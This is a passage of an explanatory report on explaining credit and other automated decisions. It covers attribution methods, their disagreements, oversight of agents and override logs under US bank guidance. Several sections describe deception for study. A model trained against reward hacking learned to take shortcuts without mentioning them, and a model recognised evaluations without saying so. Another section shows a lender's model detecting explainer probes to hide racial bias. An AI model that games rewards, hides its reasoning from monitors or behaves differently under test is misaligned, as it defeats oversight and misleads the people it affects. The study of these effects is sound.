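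It is harder to define an absent input for text and images than for a loan application. A lender can replace an applicant's income with someone else's, but a word or a pixel has no natural substitute. The software may delete a word or put a blank in its place, and either can produce text unlike anything the classifier has seen. Deletion can also change the meaning. For example, the post "Nobody should attack them" reads like a call to violence without its first word. An attribution would correctly show that "Nobody" lowered the score, but a moderator who sees only the highlighted word "attack" might draw the wrong conclusion. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, so integrated gradients can give dark areas little or no credit however much they matter. An image also has too many pixels to test every combination, so SHAP and LIME usually cover up whole patches.

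### Inputs that move together

Mixed records can be impossible when inputs depend on one another. Card use, for example, is the balance as a percentage of the limit. If the software takes the balance from the applicant and the limit from the baseline but doesn't recalculate the percentage, the three values contradict one another. The model still scores the record, and that score goes into the average. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore put balance, limit and percentage into one group and always replace all three together. This makes the explanation less specific, because a lender can't tell from a large share for the group whether to cite a high balance or a low limit. They also didn't check whether combinations across groups, such as one person's payment history with another's card use, were plausible.

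Duplicated information can change the ranking of inputs. Suppose the scorecard has two inputs for high card use, from two credit bureaus that always agree, and each carries half the original weight. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but against the flawless baseline each card-use input now gets −50, so late payments rank first at −80. If the lender groups the two card-use inputs, their combined attribution is −100 again.

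*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while attribution to groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines the effect of retraining a model. When two inputs carry the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and another on the second, with equal accuracy. According to the paper's main theorem, no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable across such models and complete all at once. The paper proposes averaging over several models. This seems useful for learning what matters in lending generally, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model that scored them, and an average could name an input that model hardly used.

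The explanation also depends on how the lender prepares the data. In a made-up lending example, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) replaces an applicant's exact age, 30, with the band "under 50". Age then becomes less important in the explanation, because being 30 is unusually young in that dataset and being under 50 is common. A bank that records the method and the baseline but not the bands therefore omits a detail that can change the explanation.

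### When methods disagree

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they sometimes give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in which order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

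The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and came from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German loan data with 20 inputs, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model.

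On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and SHAP both worked with patches and produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over noisy copies of the image, both worked with single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. Using patches rather than pixels probably explains part of the difference, but the methods also differed.

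The team showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Many of these conflicts disappear once someone states which question the explanation should answer. If a borrower asks what to change, the lender should look for counterfactuals. If an auditor asks why the borrower scored lower than a passing applicant, the lender should use Shapley values with that applicant as the baseline. Stating the question doesn't resolve conflicts between two methods meant to answer the same question, or prevent someone from choosing the question after seeing the answers.

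*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that attribution methods agree more, with the amount of disagreement adjustable during training. This could leave a bank with fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but agreement is a weak sign of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Two methods can agree because both miss the same thing.

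### What a share can't predict

A positive share for income does not necessarily mean that a higher income would raise the score further, though people often read it that way. Suppose an applicant earns €3,000 a month and the baseline is €2,000. In one model, the score rises steadily by 20 points between the two incomes and keeps rising. In another, it rises by 30 points up to €2,500, then falls by 10 points up to €3,000 and keeps falling. Income gets a share of +20 in both models, but a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

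Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods whose shares add up to the gap from the baseline and which treat each input separately when the model has no interactions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The model must come from a family flexible enough to include simple bent-line shapes like those in the income example, which neural networks easily are. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the applicant, such as rising and falling. Then

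specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better than guessing.

A worst case could be rare, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They checked these predictions by changing the input slightly and rerunning the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing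 on images.

The shares still correctly divide up the gap from the baseline, but people go wrong when they use them to predict the effect of a change. The theorem also doesn't cover simple models. Attribution recovers the behaviour of a purely linear model exactly, and the scorecard above has only eight possible applicants, so a lender can list all the scores.

For more complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the inputs and observing the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The check never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of real effects, provided the output has a known limit on how fast it can change. A typical credit model can complete that many runs in seconds, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs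 that change together.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) confirm the result and explain more precisely when it applies in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other people. SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because whatever decisions a sample of other applicants received, some tree fits all of them and also produces the explanation this applicant got. If the recipient knows that the tree has, say, at most five levels, SHAP becomes informative. The same is true of counterfactuals that aren't guaranteed to be the nearest ones.

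Real credit models have limited depth, which is encouraging, but the most common kind adds up hundreds of small trees, so limiting the depth of each tree constrains the whole model much less. An explanation can also count as "informative" while ruling out very little. The practical suggestion is to give people facts about the model along with the explanation, such as how quickly its output can change.

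### Models built to deceive

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial records, which often look different from real ones. The team trained an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. Their program then sent records that looked real to a model that decided purely by race or sex, and sent the rest to a harmless model that used an irrelevant input.

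They tested this on COMPAS, on crime figures for 1,994 US communities and on 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the irrelevant input first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The trick was somewhat less effective against SHAP, where it moved race or sex out of first place for 84% of COMPAS defendants, 85% of loan applicants and all the communities. When the harmless model used two irrelevant inputs instead of one, the rate fell to 67% for COMPAS and 71% for the communities.

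Disguising the biased model to fool LIME changed none of its decisions, but fooling SHAP changed some, which would matter to a real lender. With SHAP, the detector sometimes misclassified real people as artificial records, so the disguised program made the same decision as the openly biased model in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The hidden models were also crude. The COMPAS one rated every Black defendant as high risk and nobody else, so anyone who sorted the decisions by race would have seen the bias without needing an explanation of the model. A subtler bias would be harder to spot that way, because approval rates can differ between groups for other reasons.

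Later research has improved both attack and defence. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were better at detecting the hidden bias. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack that shows auditors and affected people systematically different comparison cases. It also reports a proof that a company can keep up the deception even if everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself. Better explainers may therefore make cheating harder, but they can't replace inspection of the model.

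### Who chooses the explanation

A complex model has no uniquely correct explanation, so a bank that refuses a loan can choose the most convenient of several defensible ones without building a deceptive model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations in which everyone wants the same thing from those in which interests conflict. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, while the bank would rather not give the applicant material for a complaint.

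A company explaining an AI decision can choose the method, its settings, the model and the comparison group. Two kinds of model trained on the same medical data made the same prediction for 94% of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. In a small invented example, changing the comparison group moved almost all the credit from one input to another.

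In the scorecard, card use got a share of 0 when the applicant and the baseline both had high card use. Likewise, if a bank compares a woman only with other women, sex will get a share of 0, however heavily the model penalises women. The bank could defend this comparison by saying that it compares like with like.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. The examiner has to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and anyone who can run the model may as well test its decisions directly. This argument is convincing for a regulator looking for discrimination, but less so for an applicant, who can't run the model and still wants to know what to do before applying again. The argument is also weak in a hospital, where the people who provide the explanation usually want the same outcome as those who read it, although how the explanation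 affects clinicians is a separate question.

### Simpler models, fixed baselines and tests

One way to avoid these problems is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow the whole calculation. Bordt and colleagues described this as the alternative if the law demands real explanations, but warned that it may hold back innovation. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research testing this against a dishonest provider.

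An interpretable model solves the problem of faithfulness, since anyone with the formula can check the score, but it doesn't settle which reason is the main one. The scorecard in this section is a single line of arithmetic, and its main reason still changed with the baseline. A lender can reduce the ambiguity by dropping the interaction term. Card use then lowers the score by 80 points and late payments by 60, whatever the order, and SHAP and integrated gradients agree for any given baseline. But which inputs count at all still depends on the baseline, and the model can no longer score the combination as riskier than the sum of its parts.

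If the lender keeps a complex model, it can at least fix the baseline in advance and record it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every attribution method rests on assumptions and offers a checklist for reporting them. For a loan refusal, the decision record would need the method and its software version, the comparison group, the grouping of inputs, any bands and the starting number for random sampling. An auditor could then reproduce the explanation and check that the lender used the same baseline for everyone. This stops the lender from choosing a baseline case by case, though it could still choose a convenient one for all cases. The right choice also depends on what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this argument about the notices that US lenders send after a refusal.

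The lender can also run a stability test on its explanations, repeating the calculation with new random samples or tiny changes to the file to check whether the leading reason stays the same. If the top two reasons keep changing places, the lender should report them as equal. A stable explanation can still be bad, since a biased comparison group skews the result the same way every time.

In a deletion test, the lender replaces the leading input with its baseline value and checks whether the score moves as expected. For the scorecard, replacing high card use with the flawless value raises the score by 120 points, more than for any other input, so the ranking passes. With the baseline of 620, replacing card use leaves the score unchanged because that person also has high card use, and late payments pass the test instead. The result therefore depends on the baseline, so a deletion test can catch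 a faulty calculation but can't show which baseline the lender should use.

Some tests remove an input and retrain the model to check whether the other inputs carry the same information. If the lender drops one of the two identical card-use inputs and retrains, the scores stay the same, even though the original model used both.

Explanations need testing because people can't judge by eye whether they are faithful to the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

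Access to the model allows much stronger checks than any of these. An examiner with the stored model file can replay decisions and compare any groups of applicants they choose. Access through a query service, where the bank runs the model and returns the answers, is weaker, because a program like the one built by Slack and colleagues could recognise artificial test records. The examiner can reduce this risk by using real applications and checking that the service gives the same scores as the bank's decision records. An examiner who also has the source code and training data could look for a hidden detector. Bordt and colleagues point out that, even then, a large system may take more staff and money to examine than a regulator has.

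## Reasons written by language models and multi-step AI agents

A language model can write an explanation for its recommendation, whereas a bank using a scorecard has to run a separate calculation to find out which inputs mattered. Suppose the bank gives a language model the whole loan file: the application form, the payslips, three months of bank statements and a letter from the applicant. The model recommends a decline and drafts a credit memo, the internal note an underwriter reads before deciding. The memo gives "irregular income" as the main reason. A hospital could also use a model to summarise a chart and explain why a patient may have sepsis, and a platform could use one to judge a post and name the rule it broke.

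A credit scorecard's reasons, such as points lost for high card balances, come from the formula that produced the score. When a language model writes a memo recommending a loan decision, the memo's reason is more text from the model, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever produced the recommendation. Someone has to test whether it does, and the right test depends on when the model wrote the reason and what the reason refers to.

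### Reasoning, justifications and citations

A language model generates each token from all the text before it, so reasoning written before a recommendation can affect that recommendation. The written reasoning is evidence of steps the model may have used, but the model also does much calculation that it never writes down. A tester can check whether the recommendation depends on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, or by changing "income varies by 40%" to "income varies by 4%", and letting the model continue from there. If the model recommends a decline whatever the edited text contains, the recommendation didn't depend on that reasoning. If the recommendation changes, the text affected it, though the written reasoning may still be incomplete.

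A justification that the underwriter requests after the model makes a recommendation can't have affected the recommendation. It is evidence of what the model can produce as a plausible reason for such a decision. This has some use, because the underwriter can check the bank statements to see whether the applicant's income really is irregular. But the income can be irregular without that being the reason for the recommendation. The same caution applies if a vendor gives the bank only a summary of the model's reasoning, since the summary is also written afterwards.

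Citations are the easiest of these texts to check, but they prove little about what caused a decision. Suppose a model removes a post and cites the platform's rule against threats. A moderator can confirm that the rule exists, its wording is current and it covers the post, but the model might have removed the post even without the rule. To find out, a tester deletes the rule from the model's instructions, or replaces it with a narrower one, and runs the post again. If the decision stays the same, the platform's wording made no difference to this post, which the platform needs to know before it rewrites the policy. The citation isn't necessarily false, because the model may have learned a similar rule in training.

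### Changing the file

A bank can test any stated reason by changing one fact in the file and comparing the new recommendation and reason with the old ones.

| What the bank changes | New recommendation | New reason | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, now steady | Approve | No mention of irregular income | The stated reason passes this test |
| Income, now steady | Decline | Still "irregular income" | The reason doesn't match the file |
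| Income, now steady | Decline | "Short time at current address" | Either there were two sufficient grounds, or the first reason was an excuse |
| Address, which the memo didn't mention | Approve | "Acceptable risk despite irregular income" | The first memo left out something that mattered |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. In the scorecard example, removing the late payments would have raised the applicant's score to 590, but the applicant would still have been refused. An unchanged decision therefore doesn't prove that a stated reason played no part. The bank can learn more by running each version of the file 50 times and comparing how often the model recommends a decline.

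Testing whether an input affects a language model's recommendations requires repeated runs, because the model can give different answers to the same text. Suppose a bank changes the address in 200 loan files and 30 recommendations change. If 10 also change when the bank reruns the original files, only about 20 of the 30 changes are likely to be due to the address.

Like the mixed records used for attribution, edited files can be inconsistent, for instance if the tester changes the payslips but not the bank statements. A pass also applies only to the model version and instructions that the bank tested.

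### Training a model not to mention something

A bank that finds unacceptable reasons in its memos may want to train the model not to write them, but the model could then act on those reasons without disclosing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a good mark without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises its tests and prints the expected answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

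Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

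If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. This was one small run that didn't involve loans, charts or posts, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a credit memo omits the real grounds for a decision. Dragan and Popa use the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

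A bank could create similar pressure if its compliance staff threw out every memo that mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood and the bank then trained a model on the rest. The model might learn to ignore the neighbourhood, or it might only learn not to mention it. Its memos would look the same in both cases, but changing the address in the files could reveal the difference.

Some newer models also need less written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the trend isn't uniform. According to Cheng, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro is still better than any current model at controlling what appears in its reasoning, though nobody knew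 this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A bank that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its tests, and it may need new ones.

### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers can also look for unwritten reasoning inside the network. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which a person can't read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe a list of activations in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. They train both copies to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to preserve information about them.

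In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. This could matter to a lender that must not consider sex. If a description of the model's activations while it reads the applicant's letter includes "probably a woman", the lender knows that the model represented this information, even though the form never asked for it. To find out whether the information affected the recommendation, the lender has to change the letter and run the file again.

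The descriptions can also be wrong. The training rewards rebuilding the numbers accurately but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but hadn't written this down. This complicates the tests on loan files, because a model that recognises an edited file as a test may treat it differently from a real application.

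Lindsey describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation has been difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical enough to support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and a bank would have even less reason to rely on them as its only evidence in a dispute over a refused loan.

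Other tools have narrower uses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* as preliminary work. It reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, small detectors for a particular pattern in a model's activations, in this case one that accompanies shortcuts. A probe could trigger an alarm when that pattern appears, but it can't explain a refusal that happened for another reason.

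Evidence from inside a model can also depend on the method of analysis. Mahale reports an earlier study of claims about a model's internal circuits, in which 73.2% of pairs of defensible analyses disagreed. The bank may not be able to do this kind of analysis if its vendor supplies only text. Fraser-Taliente's team has released trained translators for some popular open models. A bank that runs one of those models on its own computers could try them.

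### Which step caused the refusal?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, such as searching for records, running tools and calling other models. If the agent fetches the wrong credit file, the model that drafts the memo may give a perfectly accurate account of its own reasoning and never mention the search. To find the cause, an auditor can rerun one step and see how much the outcome changes on average. Mahale shows how this can go wrong with an abstract four-step chain, which is easier to follow as a loan application:

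1. The agent picks one of two greetings for the letter at random.
2. It searches for the applicant's credit file and is equally likely to fetch the right one or that of a stranger with the same name. The stranger's file is bad and the applicant's is good.
3. It picks one of two date formats at random.
4. It runs a risk check, which agrees with the file nine times in ten and gives the opposite result otherwise.

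A bad file adds 0.5 to the case for refusal, and a high-risk result adds another 0.5. In the actual run, the agent fetched the stranger's file and the risk check came back high, so the total was 1 and the bank refused the loan. The greeting and the date format had no effect on the total.

If the auditor reruns the greeting and every step after it, the search becomes a toss-up again, and the total averages 0.5 over many reruns, which is 0.5 below the actual result. Rerunning from the search instead also gives an average of 0.5, so by this measure the greeting mattered exactly as much as the wrong file. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal for every possible original run of this chain, so more reruns won't separate them. Rerunning from either the date format or the risk check gives an average of 0.95, because the file stays the same but the check has a one-in-ten chance of contradicting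 it.

The auditor can fix this by giving each later step the same random numbers as in the original run. Changing the greeting then leaves the search and the check unchanged, so its effect is zero. Rerunning the search still lowers the average to 0.5, because half the time the agent fetches the right file and the check reports low risk.

| Step rerun | Later steps use new random numbers | Later steps reuse the original random numbers | Later steps keep their original results |
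|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| File search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Date format | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk check | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column shows each step's direct effect. The search has a direct effect of −0.25, and the other −0.25 comes from its influence on the risk check. This split assumes that the check could report high risk for a good file, which happens only one time in ten, so the auditor should treat the split as approximate.

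### What a zero can hide

When the random numbers are reused, an idle step correctly gets an effect of zero, but a step that contributes to the total can get zero too. In one run in ten, the random number makes the check contradict the file, so a bad file gets a low-risk result and a good file gets a high-risk one. The total is then 0.5 whichever file the agent fetches, so rerunning the search doesn't change it, even though the file still counts directly towards the total. Mahale found this exact cancellation only when the file and the check had equal weight.

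A step that always responds the same way also gets a zero. If the risk check always agreed with the file, rerunning it alone would never change the result, however much the bank relied on it. The auditor should therefore report how often the rerun step responded differently, because if it never did, the test hasn't measured its influence.

Percentages can be misleading when a step has opposing effects. For example, a document might support approval directly but also cause a later check to raise a warning. In one of Mahale's examples, rerunning a step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30. The later step's "share" of the total is 133%. The auditor should report each effect with its sign and leave out the share.

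Even correct measurements can point to different steps, just as Shapley values can give different main reasons with different baselines. Mahale compared two rules on 60 simulated runs of the chain. One, devised by Jaineet Shah, selects the step at which the outcome became settled, which was the risk check in every run. The other selects the step whose own action made the most difference when the random numbers were reused, which was the search in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, so the bank has to say which question it is answering. For the refused applicant, the search is probably more useful, because it leads to the stranger's file.

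### What an agent's record needs

Many monitoring tools already record the order of an agent's steps. An auditor who wants to separate their effects needs more:

| What the bank records for each step | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Case number, step number and which earlier output it used | The auditor doesn't know which steps to hold fixed |
| Type of step, with its full input and output | There is no original result to compare with an alternative |
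| Random numbers that depend only on the case, step and rerun number | Changing an early step can change the numbers for later ones, and the greeting may look as important as the file again |
| Outside data the agent read, and when | The rerun may use a credit report that has since changed |
| Whether each tool is safe to run again | A test could send a second letter or move money |
| The rule that produced the final decision | The auditor can't recalculate the outcome after changing a step |

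Mahale also requires the final rule to contain no call to a language model, because the model's random variation would get mixed up with the effects of the earlier steps. To meet this requirement, a bank could use a language model to extract income and missed payments from the documents and a fixed scorecard to decide. It could then calculate reasons from the scorecard and check the extracted facts against the documents. The later version of COMPOSER partly follows this design. It applies a fixed rule to the language model's list of diagnoses, but the hospital can't tell from the list why the model chose those diagnoses.

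For steps that do involve a language model, reusing random numbers isn't always enough. Suppose the next word can be "approve", "refer" or "decline", with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% in the original run and 50%, 30% and 20% after the auditor changes an earlier step. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the word where the random number falls. With the same random number, the two runs pick the same word only 60% of the time, because the larger share for "approve" pushes "refer" further along the line. A method called maximal coupling raises this to 80%, the highest possible, but it needs the probabilities from both runs, which is why Mahale wants the original ones stored.

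The gap can be much wider when there are more possible tokens. In simulations with a slightly smaller difference between the two sets of probabilities and 32 to 100,000 possible tokens, maximal coupling always gave 82% agreement, while agreement with shared random numbers ranged from 63% down to 0.4%. These simulations used artificial probabilities, so the figures for shared random numbers may not hold for a real language model.

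Banks have little regulatory guidance on this, since the AI Act doesn't specify what credit-scoring logs must contain and US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI. Mahale also planned an experiment to test how well ordinary monitoring data identify the steps that cause a decision. It would have ranked steps by how long they took, how much text they produced and whether they came last, then compared those rankings with the steps' measured effects. Mahale predicted a poor match, with some decisive steps ranked as negligible. Mahale published the plan without running the experiment because no working system that makes regulated decisions was available.

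## Recorded human interventions: overrides, reviews and appeals

In the sample record, underwriter 118 opened a file and agreed with the recommendation four seconds later, without looking at the payslips. This may have been a single lapse. To find out whether the underwriter always works this way, the bank needs an intervention log, the part of the audit trail that records what people did with the model's output.

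### What the log holds

The made-up entry below is for a different applicant, who scored 612 and got a loan against the software's recommendation.

| Field | Sample entry | What the bank can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what authority | Underwriter 204, who may approve up to €15,000 | Was this person allowed to override? |
| What they saw | Score, recommendation and "short time in job, −25 points"; opened the payslips and a savings statement | Did they use facts the model didn't have? |
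| Time spent | File open for 6 min 40 s | Was there time to read it? |
| Own view before seeing the recommendation | "Approve" | Did the model change the underwriter's mind? |
| Action | Approved €8,000 of the €12,000 requested | Was this a full override or a compromise? |
| Reason | From the list: "information outside the model". Free text: "€15,000 in savings with us" | Is the model missing a useful input? |
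| Later outcome | After 24 months: no missed payments | Did the override turn out well? |

The log should also record each time someone agrees with the model. If the bank logs only overrides, it can't calculate how common they are, and it has no record of someone agreeing after only four seconds.

Override reasons chosen from a list are easy to count, but free text can record reasons the list omits. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for national banks and their examiners, divides overrides into three types. A policy override follows a special rule that management has made for certain applications. An informational override relies on facts the model doesn't have, such as large deposits at the bank, and an intuitive override relies on a "gut feeling". The type affects what the bank should do next, because the bank can add a missing fact to the model but not a gut feeling.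 For example, if applicants with savings keep repaying loans that the model would have refused, the bank can add savings as an input.

A stated reason is only the underwriter's own account. People can decide first and find a respectable reason afterwards, as a language model can when asked to justify a recommendation. The list of opened documents is a partial check. An underwriter who cites savings without having opened the savings statement needs to explain the basis for that reason.

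### Counting overrides

Scorecard vendors mostly agree on what high-side and low-side overrides are, but there are several ways to calculate the rates. The 1997 bulletin recommends:

High-side rate = declines above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off

Low-side rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender with a single cut-off score. Underwriters decline 300 of the 6,000 applicants above it and approve 200 of the 4,000 below it, so both override rates are 5%. If the lender divides by all 10,000 applicants instead, the rates drop to 3% and 2%, even though the underwriters' decisions are the same.

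Setting aside a range of scores for manual review can hide overrides completely. In the running example, people decide only the cases between 600 and 680. If the bank leaves those cases out of its override figures, its override rate will be zero whatever the underwriters do. The OCC considered this practice inappropriate and recommended measuring overrides from the upper end of the range, here 680. But then an approval at 650 counts as a low-side override even though the software recommended it. This bank should therefore also count decisions that go against the software's recommendation, which uses a cutoff of 640.

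### The loans nobody made

The lender can eventually find out whether its underwriters are too generous by checking the 200 low-side overrides, because those applicants got loans and either repaid them or didn't. According to the bulletin, a new borrower's quality can take up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. The 300 high-side overrides produced no loans, so the lender never sees how those applicants would have repaid and has no direct way to find out whether its underwriters are too strict.

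Even the results of the 200 loans are ambiguous. Suppose the model predicted that 18% of these borrowers would default and only 12% did. The underwriters may have picked the best applicants below the cut-off, or the model may be too pessimistic about everyone below it. To tell which, the lender would need to know how many of the 3,800 applicants its underwriters rejected would have defaulted.

BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes high-volume lenders that got this information by approving all applicants for a brief period, with low credit limits for those they would normally have declined. A lender could do the same with a random tenth of its high-side overrides, which would give it 30 loans to study. It would have to accept some losses, and the results might be misleading because people may repay €500 more reliably than the €12,000 they asked for.

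### From override reports to lighter guidance

In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC told banks to review how overrides performed, after examiners had found banks using them excessively. The OCC was concerned that too many overrides defeat the purpose of scoring. It wanted banks to set a maximum override rate, track every override by reason and phase out those they couldn't show to be effective.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued broader guidance on bank models, known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes overrides as an indication that the model has limitations or isn't performing as intended. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve results, that is often a sign that the model needs revision. A bank with many overrides therefore had to consider whether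 its staff were correcting for a bad model, in addition to the 1997 bulletin's first concern, that they were undermining a good one.

The 2011 text also warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. An underwriter whose bonus depends on a lending target has a reason to question declines but little reason to question approvals. A log with many low-side overrides and few high-side ones may therefore reflect that incentive more than the model's accuracy.

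On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance no longer covers overrides by underwriters. It names "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model is sound, so it now covers methods such as input attribution. Generative and agentic AI are outside its scope. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote allows the agencies to act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 bulletin, including the appendix with the recommended formulas.

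There is a reasonable case for the change. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that, according to industry feedback and recent OCC comments, the old guidance was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. The OCC (2026) presented the new version as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden. A small lender with 40 overrides a year would learn little from analysing them, since two or three extra defaults could be chance. A maximum override rate can also do harm if underwriters stop correcting the model's mistakes once they reach it. Banks that find override reports useful can keep producing them.

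This argument works better for small banks than for large ones. SR 26-2 is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which make enough lending decisions to learn from their overrides and already hold the data. Without the single paragraph they lost, examiners have less to cite when a large bank ignores evidence from its own underwriters. Banks also have less reason to calculate their rates in the same way without the 1997 formulas.

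Bank examiners still review overrides, however. The OCC's *Fair Lending*, an examiners' handbook that isn't on the list of rescinded documents, tells them to obtain the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type and find out how the bank documents them. Frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as the reason is a warning sign, because it suggests broad discretion that staff could use to discriminate. Examiners can compare people who got loans through low-side overrides with applicants from a protected group who scored at least as well and were refused. A bank therefore still needs a good log of its overrides. But these checks are meant to detect unequal treatment, and a bank could treat every group equally while its overrides lost money or its underwriters missed most of the model's errors.

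PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. It calls these systems "Super Intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's two forms of human control. A human in the loop approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The framework gives examiners questions they may ask but sets no requirements for banks.

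Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

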